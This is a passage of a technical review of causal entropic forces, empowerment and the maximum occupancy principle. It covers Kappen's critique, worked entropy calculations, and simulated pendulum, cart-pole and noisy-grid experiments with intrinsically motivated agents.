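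Nobody can list all the paths, so the original paper suggests that an agent could estimate the force by Monte Carlo sampling, running a model of the world forward many times with random disturbances. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Entropic Forces* describes an outside programmer's attempt to repeat an experiment from the supplementary material. The program generates random walks from the present state, 200 of them in the sample settings, and uses their endpoints to estimate how likely each one is, then moves the starting point accordingly. The programmer reports that the program does not reproduce the experiment reliably and blames an error in the code, so the failure is weak evidence against the original result. A more important difference is that the program estimates the spread of endpoints, while the formula requires the spread of whole paths.

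An agent could in principle choose all of this variety, because the bath kicks only the forced parts and a motor attached to those parts could deliver every kick. If an agent did so, anyone who knew the kicks could predict the whole path. The residual entropy would then be zero, and all the path entropy would be mutual information between the agent's actions and the path. S_c would therefore measure the realised influence of an agent that kicks at random. Later researchers built a variant of the force in which the agent's own control supplies the variation. The original formula does not require the variation to be controllable, although it is in the chosen examples. If the bath also shook objects that the agent could not move, S_c would count that shaking too.

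### Four demonstrations

The simplest demonstration is a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushes the particle to the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that random motion can follow the most diverse paths from the point farthest from the walls. All the randomness comes from kicks to the particle itself, but a speck of dust that cannot steer has the same path entropy as a particle with an engine if both move in the same random way.

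The cart and pole are a standard problem in control engineering. A pole hangs from a pivot on a cart, and the causal entropic force acts only on the cart. In the simulation, the cart swings the pole up and keeps it upright. "Causal Entropic Forces" attributes this to the small amount of energy needed to move an upright pole to any other angle. A whirling pole would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its angular momenta. The swing-up worked only if the energy associated with the force, k_B T_c, exceeded the energy needed to lift the pole, and if the horizon was longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity. The heat bath's random forces act only on the cart, so a motor on the cart could produce every future in the calculation.

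The tool-use puzzle is based on tests given to chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stands for the animal. One small disc lies in a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lies outside the tube. The large disc knocks the loose disc into the tube, where it hits the trapped disc and frees it. The large disc can then push both small discs around. The small discs add to the path entropy because they can now move in more ways, even though the bath never kicks them directly. This resembles the box on the grid, which raised the agent's empowerment when the agent could push and see it.

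In the social cooperation puzzle, two large discs are in separate compartments, each with access to one end of a string that can pull in an object. Pulling both ends together exerts much more force than pulling one. The discs start at different heights, so they have to coordinate their timing or the string will slip away from one of them. In the simulation, they line up, push down on the handles in tandem and bring the object within reach. It is harder to say here how much of the variety each disc could choose, because if one disc's imagined futures include random kicks to the other, the first disc's path entropy also includes movements that it cannot determine.

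Wissner-Gross and Freer believed theirs was the first simple physical process to complete standard animal cognition tests of this kind. They suggested that causal entropic forces might be a general, "and potentially universal", thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross went further, calling the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". He also said that the software sets its own objective.

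A participant in the forum thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* objected that one could run such a simulation, see where the discs end up, and only then label them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food. The masses and drag forces in the cooperation puzzle were indeed chosen so that pulling together would help. That is fair in itself, since people who test animals also build equipment that rewards cooperation. But a chimpanzee pulls the string because it wants the food, while the disc would pull for any object that increased the variety of its possible paths.

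Other critics questioned the physics. In the *New Yorker*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis complained that it was "made up" because real particles don't obviously behave this way. Ball (2013), discussing their article in *Stuck in the middle again*, replied that physicists often learn from imaginary laws, though he found a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company "rather over the top". Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) describes the models as suggestive but also warns that they provide no evidence that such a force exists. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): "Causal Entropic Forces"*, claimed to have published the main relations in a simpler model ten years earlier.

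### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013) goes further than these criticisms, arguing in *Comment: Causal entropic forces* that the formula would not produce the reported behaviour, because the force in the simplest examples should be exactly zero.

A walker tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to go left or right. Each step adds one bit of uncertainty, so ten steps add ten bits, wherever the walker starts. Kappen extends this to any process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state (a first-order Markov process). Wissner-Gross and Freer use this property to derive their formula.

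The probability of a path in such a process is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the surprise of a path is the sum of the surprises of its steps. Averaging over all paths from a starting state x₀, with T steps and no physical units, gives

S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + Σ ∫ q_t(x_t|x₀) s_t(x_t) dx_t, with the sum running from t = 1 to T − 1.

Here s_t(x_t) is the entropy of the next step from state x_t, and q_t(x_t|x₀) is the probability that the system is in x_t at time t. The starting state can therefore affect the path entropy only by changing the entropy of the first step or the probability of reaching states where later steps have more or less entropy.

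With Gaussian noise, the entropy of a step depends only on the size and shape of the noise. Gravity, springs and the weight of the pole change where the next step is centred but not how widely it spreads. If the noise is the same everywhere, each s_t is a constant, so its average doesn't depend on where the paths go. The path entropy is then the same for every starting state, so its gradient and the force are both zero, however short the time step.

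The formula with the kicks gives the same result. Equally large kicks to the left and right are equally likely. With uniform noise, the paths that follow them are equally surprising on average, so their contributions cancel.

If the noise varies from place to place, the path entropy can depend on the starting state, and the force then pulls the system towards noisier places. If half of a floor vibrates, for example, an object that follows this force will tend to move towards the vibrating half, whether or not it can control where the vibration sends it.

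Kappen also argues that absorbing walls, which remove any path that touches them, could make the entropy depend on the starting state, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the system's interaction with the walls. He notes that the walls in the 2013 examples are elastic. He treats a path that bounces as the mirror image of one that would have continued through the wall, so bouncing does not reduce the variety of paths. This reasoning works only if the state includes momentum. If the state included only position, a short step away from the wall and a longer step that bounced off it could end at the same point and count as one outcome. A Gaussian step that started at the wall would lose exactly one bit of entropy in this way, so path entropy would be higher in the middle of the box.

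That would be a hidden variable, another of Kappen's exceptions. When an observer cannot see part of the state, the visible part may no longer be a first-order Markov process, and the sum over steps no longer applies. Kappen thinks hidden variables might explain the tool-use and cooperation results but not the particle in the box or the pole. He adds that Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention that their results need hidden variables.

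His last exception concerns continuous time. As the time step shrinks to zero, the path entropy diverges, so the original definition becomes unusable. It can be replaced with a relative entropy, which compares the probabilities of paths under the actual dynamics with their probabilities under some reference dynamics. This quantity is finite and can depend on the starting state, so its gradient may provide the reported force. It also equals a standard measure of control cost, the average squared difference between the two dynamics, scaled by the noise and summed over time. But its value depends on the reference dynamics, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify.

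The two authors do not appear to have published a reply.

### Whole paths and endpoints

Kappen's argument concerns the entropy of whole paths and does not carry over to the entropy of the endpoint. Suppose a building has an east lobby and a west lobby. In each, a fair coin toss sends a visitor into one of two rooms, and a second toss picks one of that room's two exits. In the east, both rooms open onto the same two streets. In the west, the four exits open onto four different streets. The two tosses give a path entropy of 2 bits in either lobby, but the endpoint entropy is 1 bit in the east and 2 bits in the west. The missing bit in the east is the uncertainty that remains about which room the visitor went through when the final street is known.

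The same thing happens with Gaussian noise. Suppose a ball receives two random kicks, each with a variance of 1. Between the kicks, any displacement doubles on a ridge and halves in a valley. The final position therefore has a variance of 2² + 1 = 5 on the ridge and (½)² + 1 = 1.25 in the valley. This fourfold difference in variance makes the endpoint entropy one bit higher on the ridge, although the path entropy is the same in both places.

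A simulation that estimates entropy from endpoints can therefore produce a force in systems where Kappen's proof gives zero. This could explain how the original simulations worked, if the outside programmer read the supplementary material correctly, but their behaviour would then be evidence for a different quantity from the one in the formula. Using only endpoints is also an extreme case of Kappen's hidden variables, since it leaves out every state along the way.

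Endpoint entropy, like path entropy, measures the variety of futures rather than the visitor's control over them. If the visitor can choose the room and the door, empowerment is 1 bit in the east lobby and 2 bits in the west, equal to the endpoint entropies. If the coins decide, empowerment is zero in both lobbies, but the endpoint entropies are unchanged.

### Branches made of choices

Public accounts of causal entropic forces often treated control over futures and diversity of futures as the same idea. Inside Science reported that intelligence stems from an impulse "to seize control of future events", and in his slides *The Cyber Physical Limits of Control*, Wissner-Gross equates "Keeping Options Open" with maximising causal entropy under constraints. In the 2013 forum thread, a commenter who worked with Daniel Polani, one of the originators of empowerment, called the two concepts "essentially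 identical".

Empowerment and the entropy of future paths become nearly identical if every branch in the future is a choice. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, adapted the causal entropic principle to groups of animals or people in this way. In their simplest example, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but the agents do not know which is which. Mann and Garnett assume that all five final options are equally likely for each agent, and average over the two possible arrangements of the doors. The probability that all eight agents choose the same door is then about 17%, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. Maximising the entropy of future paths therefore makes the group more likely to stay together.

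In this world, the door with four options gives an agent 2 bits of empowerment and the other door gives none. Counting paths gives the same ranking because nothing happens by chance. Kappen's result does not apply here because the number of choices, and so the entropy of the next step, differs from place to place. Mann and Garnett use equal probabilities to represent an observer's ignorance of what the agents will do, without assuming that the agents try to maximise entropy.

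### Which way the explanation runs

A causal entropic force might not explain intelligence even if it worked as reported. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presents Wissner-Gross's conjecture that intelligent behaviour emerges from an agent's effort to secure its future freedom of action. In a comment under his post *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, the AI researcher Alex Turner quotes a *New Yorker* summary of the 2013 proposal and replies, "I think they have this backwards". He argues that intelligent agents often keep their options open because doing so helps them achieve their goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek similar means, such as money or freedom of movement.

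The demonstrations cannot show which of these explanations is correct. At most, they show that seeking diverse futures is enough to produce behaviour that looks purposeful in a few carefully designed settings. Behaviour alone can be misleading, as Andrecut (2025) shows in *Entropically Driven Agents* with simulated walkers that do not plan. They move at random on a grid and stop when they touch at least two others. They form a cluster that spans the grid when they occupy about 46% of the sites, whereas particles placed at random do so at about 59%.

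Goals also explain why agents give options up, which a drive for options does not. A traveller who saves money can go to many places, and buying a ticket rules out most of them. Wanting to visit a friend in Lisbon is a reason both to save and to buy the ticket, but wanting to keep every destination available is only a reason to save. An animal could still have a drive for options alongside its other goals, and Turner himself thinks it plausible that people have rules of thumb that lead them to preserve their power.

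His objection also applies to empowerment, because he thinks the ability to achieve goals in general is a better measure of power than the information-theoretic one. The remote control with eight pictures gives its owner three bits of empowerment, but most people would rather have a switch for the only heater in a cold house, which gives one bit.

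## The inverted pendulum: separating the torque from the noise

Gravity amplifies any disturbance to an upright pole. A light push from a motor and a light gust of wind both grow into a large swing within about a second. Both make the pole's future more varied, but only the push gives the agent any control. Tiomkin and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate empowerment for systems like this, in which positions, speeds and forces vary continuously.

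### From small pushes to bits

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) had already shown that a simulated pendulum can swing up and balance by maximising its empowerment. The program listed every action sequence, which gave 125 sequences for five torques and three steps. The computing time grows with the square of that number. At the 2024 paper's resolution of one millisecond per step, planning half a second ahead would require 5⁵⁰⁰ sequences.

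Tiomkin and colleagues avoid the list by assuming that the agent's pushes and the random disturbances are small. They first calculate the path the system would follow without control or noise. A small push makes the system deviate from this path roughly in proportion to the size of the push. Treating the deviation as exactly proportional is called linearisation. The uncontrolled path still follows the full equations of motion.

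The next step is to work out how much each action changes each later state. An action at step r changes the next state by an amount g, the control gain. At every later step, the dynamics multiply the deviation by a matrix J, the Jacobian, which contains the change in each part of the next state per unit of change in each part of the present one. The sensitivity of the state at step s to the action at step r is therefore

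∂x_s/∂a_r = J_{s−1} ⋯ J_{r+1} g.

In one dimension, each J is an ordinary number. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, it is 2.6 times as large after ten steps.

The pendulum in the 2024 paper has a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m. Suppose a kick adds 1 radian per second to its speed. If the pendulum is upright, the linear approximation puts it 0.73 radians off its path half a second later, with 2.5 radians per second of extra speed. If it is hanging down, it is only 0.32 radians off its path and has almost no extra speed, because half a second is a quarter of its natural period and it is about to swing back.

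These sensitivities form a matrix F, with a column for each action and a row for each quantity the agent observes. The columns overlap because pushing now and pushing a millisecond later have nearly the same effect. The singular value decomposition removes this overlap by finding patterns of action that move the outcome in perpendicular directions. Each pattern has a singular value, the factor by which the dynamics multiply the pattern's strength. If the agent observes only the pendulum's final angle and speed, at most two singular values are above zero, even with 500 actions.

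Each pattern works like a separate telegraph line. The agent has a limited total power P, where power means the variance of its actions, and divides it among the lines. Empowerment is the sum of their capacities under the best division:

E(s) = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the powers σᵢ add up to P.

Here ρᵢ is the square of the i-th singular value, and the 1 is the variance of the observation noise. Tiomkin and colleagues describe ρᵢ as the singular value itself, but the formula needs the square because doubling a deviation quadruples its variance. Chung and colleagues restate the formula with the matrix F on both sides of the action variances, which has the same effect as squaring.

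Engineers call the best division of power water-filling. Suppose two patterns have singular values of 2 and 1, so their squares are 4 and 1. With a total power of 2.75, the agent should put 1.75 into the stronger pattern and 1 into the weaker one, which gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits. Putting all the power into the stronger pattern would give only 1.79 bits, because each extra bit from a pattern requires about four times the power. If the total power were below 0.75, the agent should use only the stronger pattern.

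### A push, a gust and a blurred reading

The formula has no separate term for process noise, but a one-dimensional example can include it. Suppose the agent takes an action with variance 1, and a random disturbance with variance v acts on the system at the same moment. The dynamics multiply both by a gain λ, and the agent observes the result with noise of variance 1.

The variance of the reading is λ²(1 + v) + 1 before anyone knows the action. Once the action is known, the remaining variance is λ²v + 1. The entropy of a Gaussian quantity is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the constant disappears when one subtracts the residual entropy from the predictive entropy:

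E = ½ log₂ [ (λ²(1 + v) + 1) / (λ²v + 1) ].

Gaussian actions are the best choice here because, for a given variance, no distribution has a higher entropy than the Gaussian.

The entropy of a continuous outcome depends on the unit of measurement. The same uncertain angle has 5.84 bits more entropy in degrees than in radians. Only differences in entropy are meaningful, so the table shows how far the predictive entropy rises above its value in the first row. Mutual information does not depend on the unit, because it is the difference between two entropies and a change of unit shifts both equally.

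| Gain λ | Variance v of the process noise | Rise in predictive entropy (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 3.58 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.58 | 0.16 |

Raising the gain from 1 to 4 helps the agent because its action becomes easier to distinguish from the observation noise. Raising it from 4 to 16 adds 1.97 bits of predictive entropy, but 1.85 of those bits are residual entropy from the amplified disturbance. At very high gains, the observation noise no longer matters, but the gain amplifies the action and the disturbance equally, so the disturbance still has a quarter of the action's variance. Empowerment therefore can't exceed ½ log₂(1 + 1/v), which is 1.16 bits for v = 0.25, while predictive entropy keeps growing without limit as the gain rises.

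Without process noise, empowerment would also grow without limit as the gain rises, from 0.50 bits at a gain of 1 to 2.04 bits at a gain of 4 and 4.00 bits at a gain of 16.

More process noise raises predictive entropy and lowers empowerment. At a gain of 4, raising v from 0.25 to 4 adds 0.97 bits of predictive entropy and cuts empowerment from 1.04 to 0.16 bits.

### Why the observation noise matters

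An agent can move towards higher empowerment only if some states have more of it than others. In a large class of systems, these differences disappear if the agent can observe its whole path perfectly.

Suppose the next state is always f(x) + ga + η, where x is the present state, a is the action, and η is process noise. The function f can be arbitrarily complicated, but the gain g and the distribution of the noise do not depend on x. Someone who knows f and sees the whole path can subtract f(x) from each next state, which leaves ga + η. These remainders contain all the information in the path about the actions. They do not depend on f or on the starting state, so neither does the empowerment over the path. A pendulum, for example, has the same path empowerment whether it starts upright or hanging down. In one dimension, with action power p and noise variance v at each step, the path empowerment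 after n steps is n × ½ log₂(1 + g²p/v).

This parallels, for control, Kappen's argument that uniform noise makes path entropy the same everywhere. It also resembles the case Salge and colleagues describe, in which a sensor that records every past action makes all states equally good.

States can therefore differ only if the agent loses some information about its path. It may see only the endpoint, as in the east lobby of the two-lobby building, where different rooms lead to the same street.

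The pendulum's equations add the random torque to the agent's torque, so gravity amplifies both by the same factors. In the linear approximation, if the agent observes the final angle and speed perfectly, its empowerment is log₂(1 + P/(2v)) wherever it starts, where P is the total power and v is the variance of the random torque at each step. Observation noise makes empowerment depend on the starting state. Gravity doesn't amplify this noise, so it hides less of the effect of the agent's torque where the amplification is stronger.

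The observation noise therefore has to be a suitable size. Jung and colleagues found that with too little noise in their simulations, nearly every action had a distinguishable result and empowerment was close to its maximum in every state. Too much noise blurred the results of different actions together, so they chose the amount for each task by trial and error. Tiomkin and colleagues describe observation noise as setting the resolution at which the agent sees the final state. So the empowerment of an upright pendulum depends on an assumption about the agent's senses as well as on the physics.

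### Choosing when to act and when to look

Tiomkin and colleagues also generalise empowerment by letting the periods of action and observation vary. The agent acts for Tₐ steps, waits for ΔT steps, and then observes every state until step Tₑ. Generalised empowerment is the largest mutual information between those actions and observations. In the original version, the agent acts throughout and observes only the final state. Changing the three parameters selects a different block of the sensitivity matrix but leaves the rest of the calculation the same.

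With Tₐ = 1 and ΔT = 0, the agent acts once at the start and then observes the whole path that follows. Tiomkin and colleagues call this a "kicked" version of the causal entropic force. Unlike the original force, which depends on the variety of future paths whatever its cause, the kicked version depends only on the variety caused by the first action.

The kicked version also responds differently to uniform noise than the original force does. If the agent sees the path perfectly, the first step contains all the information the path holds about the kick, and the kicked version is the same everywhere. But if each reading is noisy, later states help to identify the kick, especially where the dynamics have amplified it. The kicked version can therefore push a pendulum upwards in a system where, by Kappen's argument, the original force is zero. Its success is evidence for a different quantity that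 includes a noisy observer.

If the agent acts once and observes only a distant future state, its empowerment is closely related to a Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast a tiny disturbance grows or shrinks over time. The usual exponents cover disturbances in any direction, while Tiomkin and colleagues' *control Lyapunov exponents* are limited to those the agent's action can produce.

In the one-dimensional example without process noise, empowerment is close to log₂ λ when the gain is large. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, log₂ λ rises by about 0.14 bits per step, which is the Lyapunov exponent in bits. Empowerment is therefore high where the system is unstable in a direction the agent can push. With process noise, empowerment eventually stops rising, although the exponent is the same.

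### Swinging up without a goal

Tiomkin and colleagues tested three versions on the pendulum: the original empowerment, the controlled Lyapunov exponent and the kicked causal entropic force. The pendulum started at rest, hanging down. At each moment, the controller applied the permitted torque that led to the state with the highest value. It received no reward for reaching the top. The horizon was half a second.

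The motor could apply at most 1 newton metre of torque in either direction. Gravity exerts up to 9.8 newton metres on this pendulum, so a steady push could hold it only about 6 degrees from the vertical. Lifting it to the top takes 19.6 joules, and the motor supplies at most 1 joule for every radian the pendulum moves in the direction of the push. The motor therefore has to push with the motion as the pendulum swings back and forth through a total of more than three full turns before it can reach the top.

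In all three versions, the controller pushed at full strength while the pendulum swung back and forth. The pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds with the original empowerment and about 10 seconds with each of the other two. The torque then fell to very small values, which were enough to keep the pendulum upright.

The controller's half-second horizon is far too short to cover the whole swing-up, but building up speed raises empowerment long before the pendulum can reach the top within that time. Gravity pulls small deviations back most strongly when the pendulum hangs down. This pull weakens as the pendulum rises and vanishes when it is horizontal, and above that gravity amplifies deviations. A pendulum moving fast enough to climb within half a second therefore responds more to the motor than one that hangs still.

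Tiomkin and colleagues observe that the resulting landscapes and paths resemble those from optimal control, in which a designer specifies the goal and a program finds the best route to it. Jung and colleagues had already given a standard optimisation method the explicit goal of balancing the pendulum as quickly as possible, and it produced nearly the same behaviour as empowerment.

The double pendulum is harder because it has two links and its motion can be chaotic. The 2024 controller could apply torque only at the joint between the links, but it still brought both links upright from a hanging start and balanced them. This surprised the researchers because the motor cannot push the system in every direction. Jung and colleagues had obtained a handstand from a similar two-link robot, but they gave it a balancing action that an engineer had designed for that position, which the 2024 controller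 did not need.

In the cart-and-pole task, a 1 kg pole hung from a 10 kg cart, and the controller pushed the cart with a force of at most 1 newton. The controller raised the pole within a 20-second run.

These results show that empowerment can guide a weak motor to an unstable position, but not that subtracting the noise was necessary. The pendulum calculation used observation noise of the same size in every state, so the residual entropy was also the same everywhere, and subtracting it could not change which state came out best. Chung and colleagues' formula shows this, because it maximises half the logarithm of the determinant of the final state's covariance matrix, which is the state's predictive entropy up to a constant. An agent that sought the most varied endpoints its own imagined torques could produce would have behaved in the same way.

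Telling the two motives apart would require a place with strong process noise. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the agent can choose between a quiet place with a gain of 4 and v = 0.25, and a noisy place with a gain of 1 and v = 20. The noisy place has slightly higher predictive entropy, so an entropy-seeking agent goes there and has 0.03 bits of empowerment. An empowerment-seeking agent chooses the quiet place and has 1.04 bits.

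### Harder bodies and stronger noise

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method leads an agent only to the few points in the state space that are most sensitive to its actions. They also think a controller that always takes the best next step is unlikely to manage a system as complex as a humanoid robot. To address both problems, they suggest combining empowerment with particular goals and with learning. They expect that limited power will prevent a controller that seeks sensitive states from making the system unstable, but they leave the proof to later work. They also leave open why a method that uses only information about nearby states behaves so much like optimal control, which uses information about the whole problem.

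The controller in the experiments used the exact equations of motion, but the method needs only the matrix of sensitivities near the present state. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) describes how a neural network can learn this matrix from samples, and even from images.

Later tests support the warning about complex bodies. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, applied the 2024 method to four simulated systems and measured how high the tip or head was at the end, from 0 for hanging down to 1 for fully upright. The cart and pole reached 0.9996. A double pendulum reached only 0.54, but its motor was at the base, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier success with a motor between the links. A triple pendulum with a motor at every joint reached 0.34, and a flat humanoid figure hanging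 by its feet reached 0.40.

Shah and Tiomkin also tried a controller that chose plans whose states were as spread out as possible. It scored 0.55 on the cart and pole and lower on the other three systems, and balanced none of the four. A plan that visits many different states has to keep moving, which conflicts with standing still at the top. Variety within a plan also differs from predictive future-state entropy, which can be high for an agent that is currently at rest.

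Their alternative, controllable information production, scored above 0.93 on all four systems. It measures how fast small disturbances would grow along a planned path if nobody corrected them, by adding up the path's positive Lyapunov exponents. Despite its name, it has no term for the effect of the agent's actions. On the same path, an upright pole would get the same score whether or not its motor was connected. Comparing it with empowerment is also complicated, because Shah and Tiomkin's controller searched many possible plans and the empowerment controller did not.

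Planning does seem to explain some of the difference. Chung and colleagues tested empowerment on a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which they dropped from above the ground. With the standard controller, its empowerment fluctuated wildly and then fell to a low value. With a controller that optimised empowerment over whole plans, the hopper recovered from the fall and settled into a crouch, where it was easier to control than in a fully straight posture. They also followed the suggestion to add goals. On pendulum tasks that rewarded only an upright position, combining empowerment with the reward worked at least as well as using either alone.

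Strong process noise causes a different problem. The standard calculation is open-loop, so it considers only fixed sequences of torques, which cannot correct for a gust of wind. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) illustrates this with a narrow bridge on a grid, where random gusts may push the agent into the water. Many fixed action sequences end in the water, so ordinary empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge and the agent never crosses to the larger area on the other side. When the calculation allows actions to respond to each gust, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge.

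Process empowerment, the 2025 paper's new measure, measures how much the actions and the observed intermediate states together reveal about the final state, so it also includes some process noise. Suppose a fair coin lands after the first step and stays where it is, and the agent can see it but cannot touch it. Seeing the coin makes the final state certain, so process empowerment is 1 bit, although the agent has no control. The paper describes a way to exclude this contribution, but uses the version that includes it because that version is easier to compute. The paper covers only discrete worlds and leaves continuous systems such as the pendulum to future work.

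## The noisy room: agents that seek entropy against agents that seek control

The pendulum experiments could not distinguish agents that seek control from agents that seek variety, because the noise was the same in every state. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, built simulated worlds in which one region is noisier than the rest. Their agents have an adjustable setting that makes noise either attractive or worthless to them. The researchers also ran empowerment agents in the noise-free versions of two of these worlds.

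### The maximum occupancy principle

Most theories of motivation assume that an animal moves around in order to find food and other rewards. The maximum occupancy principle reverses this: the animal eats so that it can keep moving, and its aim is to take as many different paths of actions and states as possible. An agent of this kind follows the policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state) with the highest value of

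V(s) = expected value of Σ γᵗ [ α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t,a_t) ], with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here A is a single action and S′ is the next state. The first term is the action entropy, which measures how unpredictably the agent acts. The second is the residual entropy of the next state. The weights α and β set how much each term counts, and only their ratio affects behaviour. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. A step ten moves ahead counts about a third as much as the present one with γ = 0.9, and about nine tenths as much with γ = 0.99.

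Death is an absorbing state, where the only available action is to stay. Both entropies remain zero from then on, so the agent avoids dying even without a reward for surviving.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose entropy because they wanted a measure that adds up over time. They required that a rare step add more occupancy than a common one, that the measure vary smoothly with probability, and that the occupancy of a two-step path equal the sum over its steps. They proved that only the negative logarithm of the probability, multiplied by a constant, meets these conditions, and its average is entropy. The proof treats an action and its outcome as one step, which gives them equal weight. Most of the experiments, however, count only the action entropy (α = 1, β = 0).

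### The term that changes sign

The chain rule for entropy shows how this objective relates to empowerment. The uncertainty about an action and its outcome together equals the uncertainty about the action plus the residual uncertainty about the outcome:

H(A,S′|s) = H(A|s) + H(S′|A,s).

With α = β = 1, the agent maximises this joint entropy, summed over time. Mutual information contains the same residual entropy with a minus sign, so a positive β rewards the uncertainty that empowerment subtracts. The table compares the two objectives in four small worlds. Occupancy scores are in bits for a single step, with α = 1 and an agent that chooses each action with equal probability.

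| World | Action entropy | Residual entropy | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 0 | Score, β = −1 | Empowerment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four buttons, each with its own picture | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four dead buttons and a screen with sixteen random pictures | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Four buttons that all bring up the same picture | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One lamp on a switch, one on a coin toss | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

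With β = 1, the random screen gets the highest score. With β = 0, it ties with the working buttons, because an agent can press buttons that do nothing just as unpredictably as buttons that work. Action entropy depends on how many actions the modeller lists, whether or not their effects differ. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues left moves into walls off the list in their standard grid, and the agent's behaviour changed when they gave it nine moves everywhere instead.

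They also remark that a negative β would approximate empowerment, since the agent would then prefer predictable transitions. With β = −1, the score is H(A|s) − H(S′|A,s), which equals the mutual information when the action and the outcome have the same entropy. This ranks the working buttons above the random screen, as empowerment does. But four buttons that do the same thing get the maximum score, and a coin toss lowers the score even when it doesn't interfere with the agent's switch.

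Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method, from 2010, leaves out the entropy of transitions for a related reason. The method is unrelated to causal entropic forces, despite the similar name. "Causal" means that each action may depend only on what has already happened. The method predicts how people will act by finding the most random policy that fits their past behaviour. Suppose a driver has two equally good routes to work, and on one of them a police officer sends cars left or right at random. If the model maximised the entropy of whole paths, it would make all three possible paths equally likely and predict that the driver takes the officer's route two thirds of the time. An occupancy agent with α = β = 1 has the same two-to-one preference for an action with two equally likely results over an action with one, if the future looks the same afterwards. Ziebart's method predicts even odds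 because the driver doesn't decide which way the officer points, and the method counts only the entropy of the driver's own choices.

With β = 0, the occupancy objective is the same as that of maximum entropy reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero. These methods normally add action entropy to a reward so that an agent keeps trying different actions.

### A room that ignores the agent

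The grid has four rooms of five by five cells, joined by narrow openings, with food in the far corner of each. The agent can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay where it is. Each step uses one unit of energy, and the agent dies when it has none left. With β = 0 and no noise, it wanders through all four rooms while it has energy to spare, and heads for food with little or no variation when its energy is low.

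In the noisy version, an agent in the bottom right room is equally likely to move to any neighbouring cell or stay where it is, whatever action it takes. In the middle of the room, nine outcomes are possible, so the residual entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The agent's choice among nine actions contributes at most 3.17 bits, as in the other rooms. With the residual entropy weighted by β = 0.3, one of the values in the experiment, a step in the noisy room is worth up to 4.12 bits, compared with 3.17 bits elsewhere. One-step empowerment in the same cell is zero because the action doesn't affect where the agent ends up.

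Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that agents spent more time in the noisy room as β increased and less as γ increased. An agent with a higher γ gives more weight to the food it will need later. The noisy room also contains food, but the agent cannot walk to it on purpose. A full store of energy lasts 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, an event 100 steps away has about 0.003% of the weight of a present one, and with γ = 0.99 it has 37%. An agent with a low γ therefore gives little weight to starvation until it is close, and by then the agent cannot steer out of the room.

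An agent that has a positive β and plans far ahead thus needs some control, but only to protect its future entropy. If somebody delivered food to the noisy room, this agent would have no reason to leave. An empowerment agent would still have a reason to leave, because its actions would have no effect there.

A positive β rewards randomness anywhere in the state, including in other creatures, so in another simulation it led an agent to leave a fence open for a pet that moved at random.

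### A cart with an unreliable half

The second test uses a pole standing on a cart that moves along a short track. The agent "dies" if the pole tilts by more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches either end of the track. The agent can push the cart hard or gently in either direction, or do nothing. On the right half of the track, each push fails with probability η, in which case no force acts on the cart.

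The agent spent more time on the unreliable half as β increased, whatever the failure rate. With β = 1, the time it spent there first rose with the failure rate and then fell. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a form of stochastic resonance, in which an intermediate amount of noise has the greatest effect. The entropy of a single push may explain this. A push that may fail is like a biased coin toss, so its residual entropy rises to 1 bit at η = 0.5 and returns to zero at η = 1, when every push fails. Meanwhile, the agent gets steadily worse at keeping the pole up as η rises.

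Empowerment only falls as the failure rate rises. On the reliable half, the five actions have five different results, so the one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. At η = 0.5, the agent does best by choosing evenly among the four pushes. These would carry 2 bits if they always worked, but half of them fail, so empowerment is 1 bit. At η = 1, every push fails and empowerment is zero.

The agent with β = 0 avoided the unreliable half, and spent less time there the more often pushes failed. Failed pushes made it more likely to drop the pole and lose all its later choices. They did not reduce its action entropy directly, since it could still choose among five actions.

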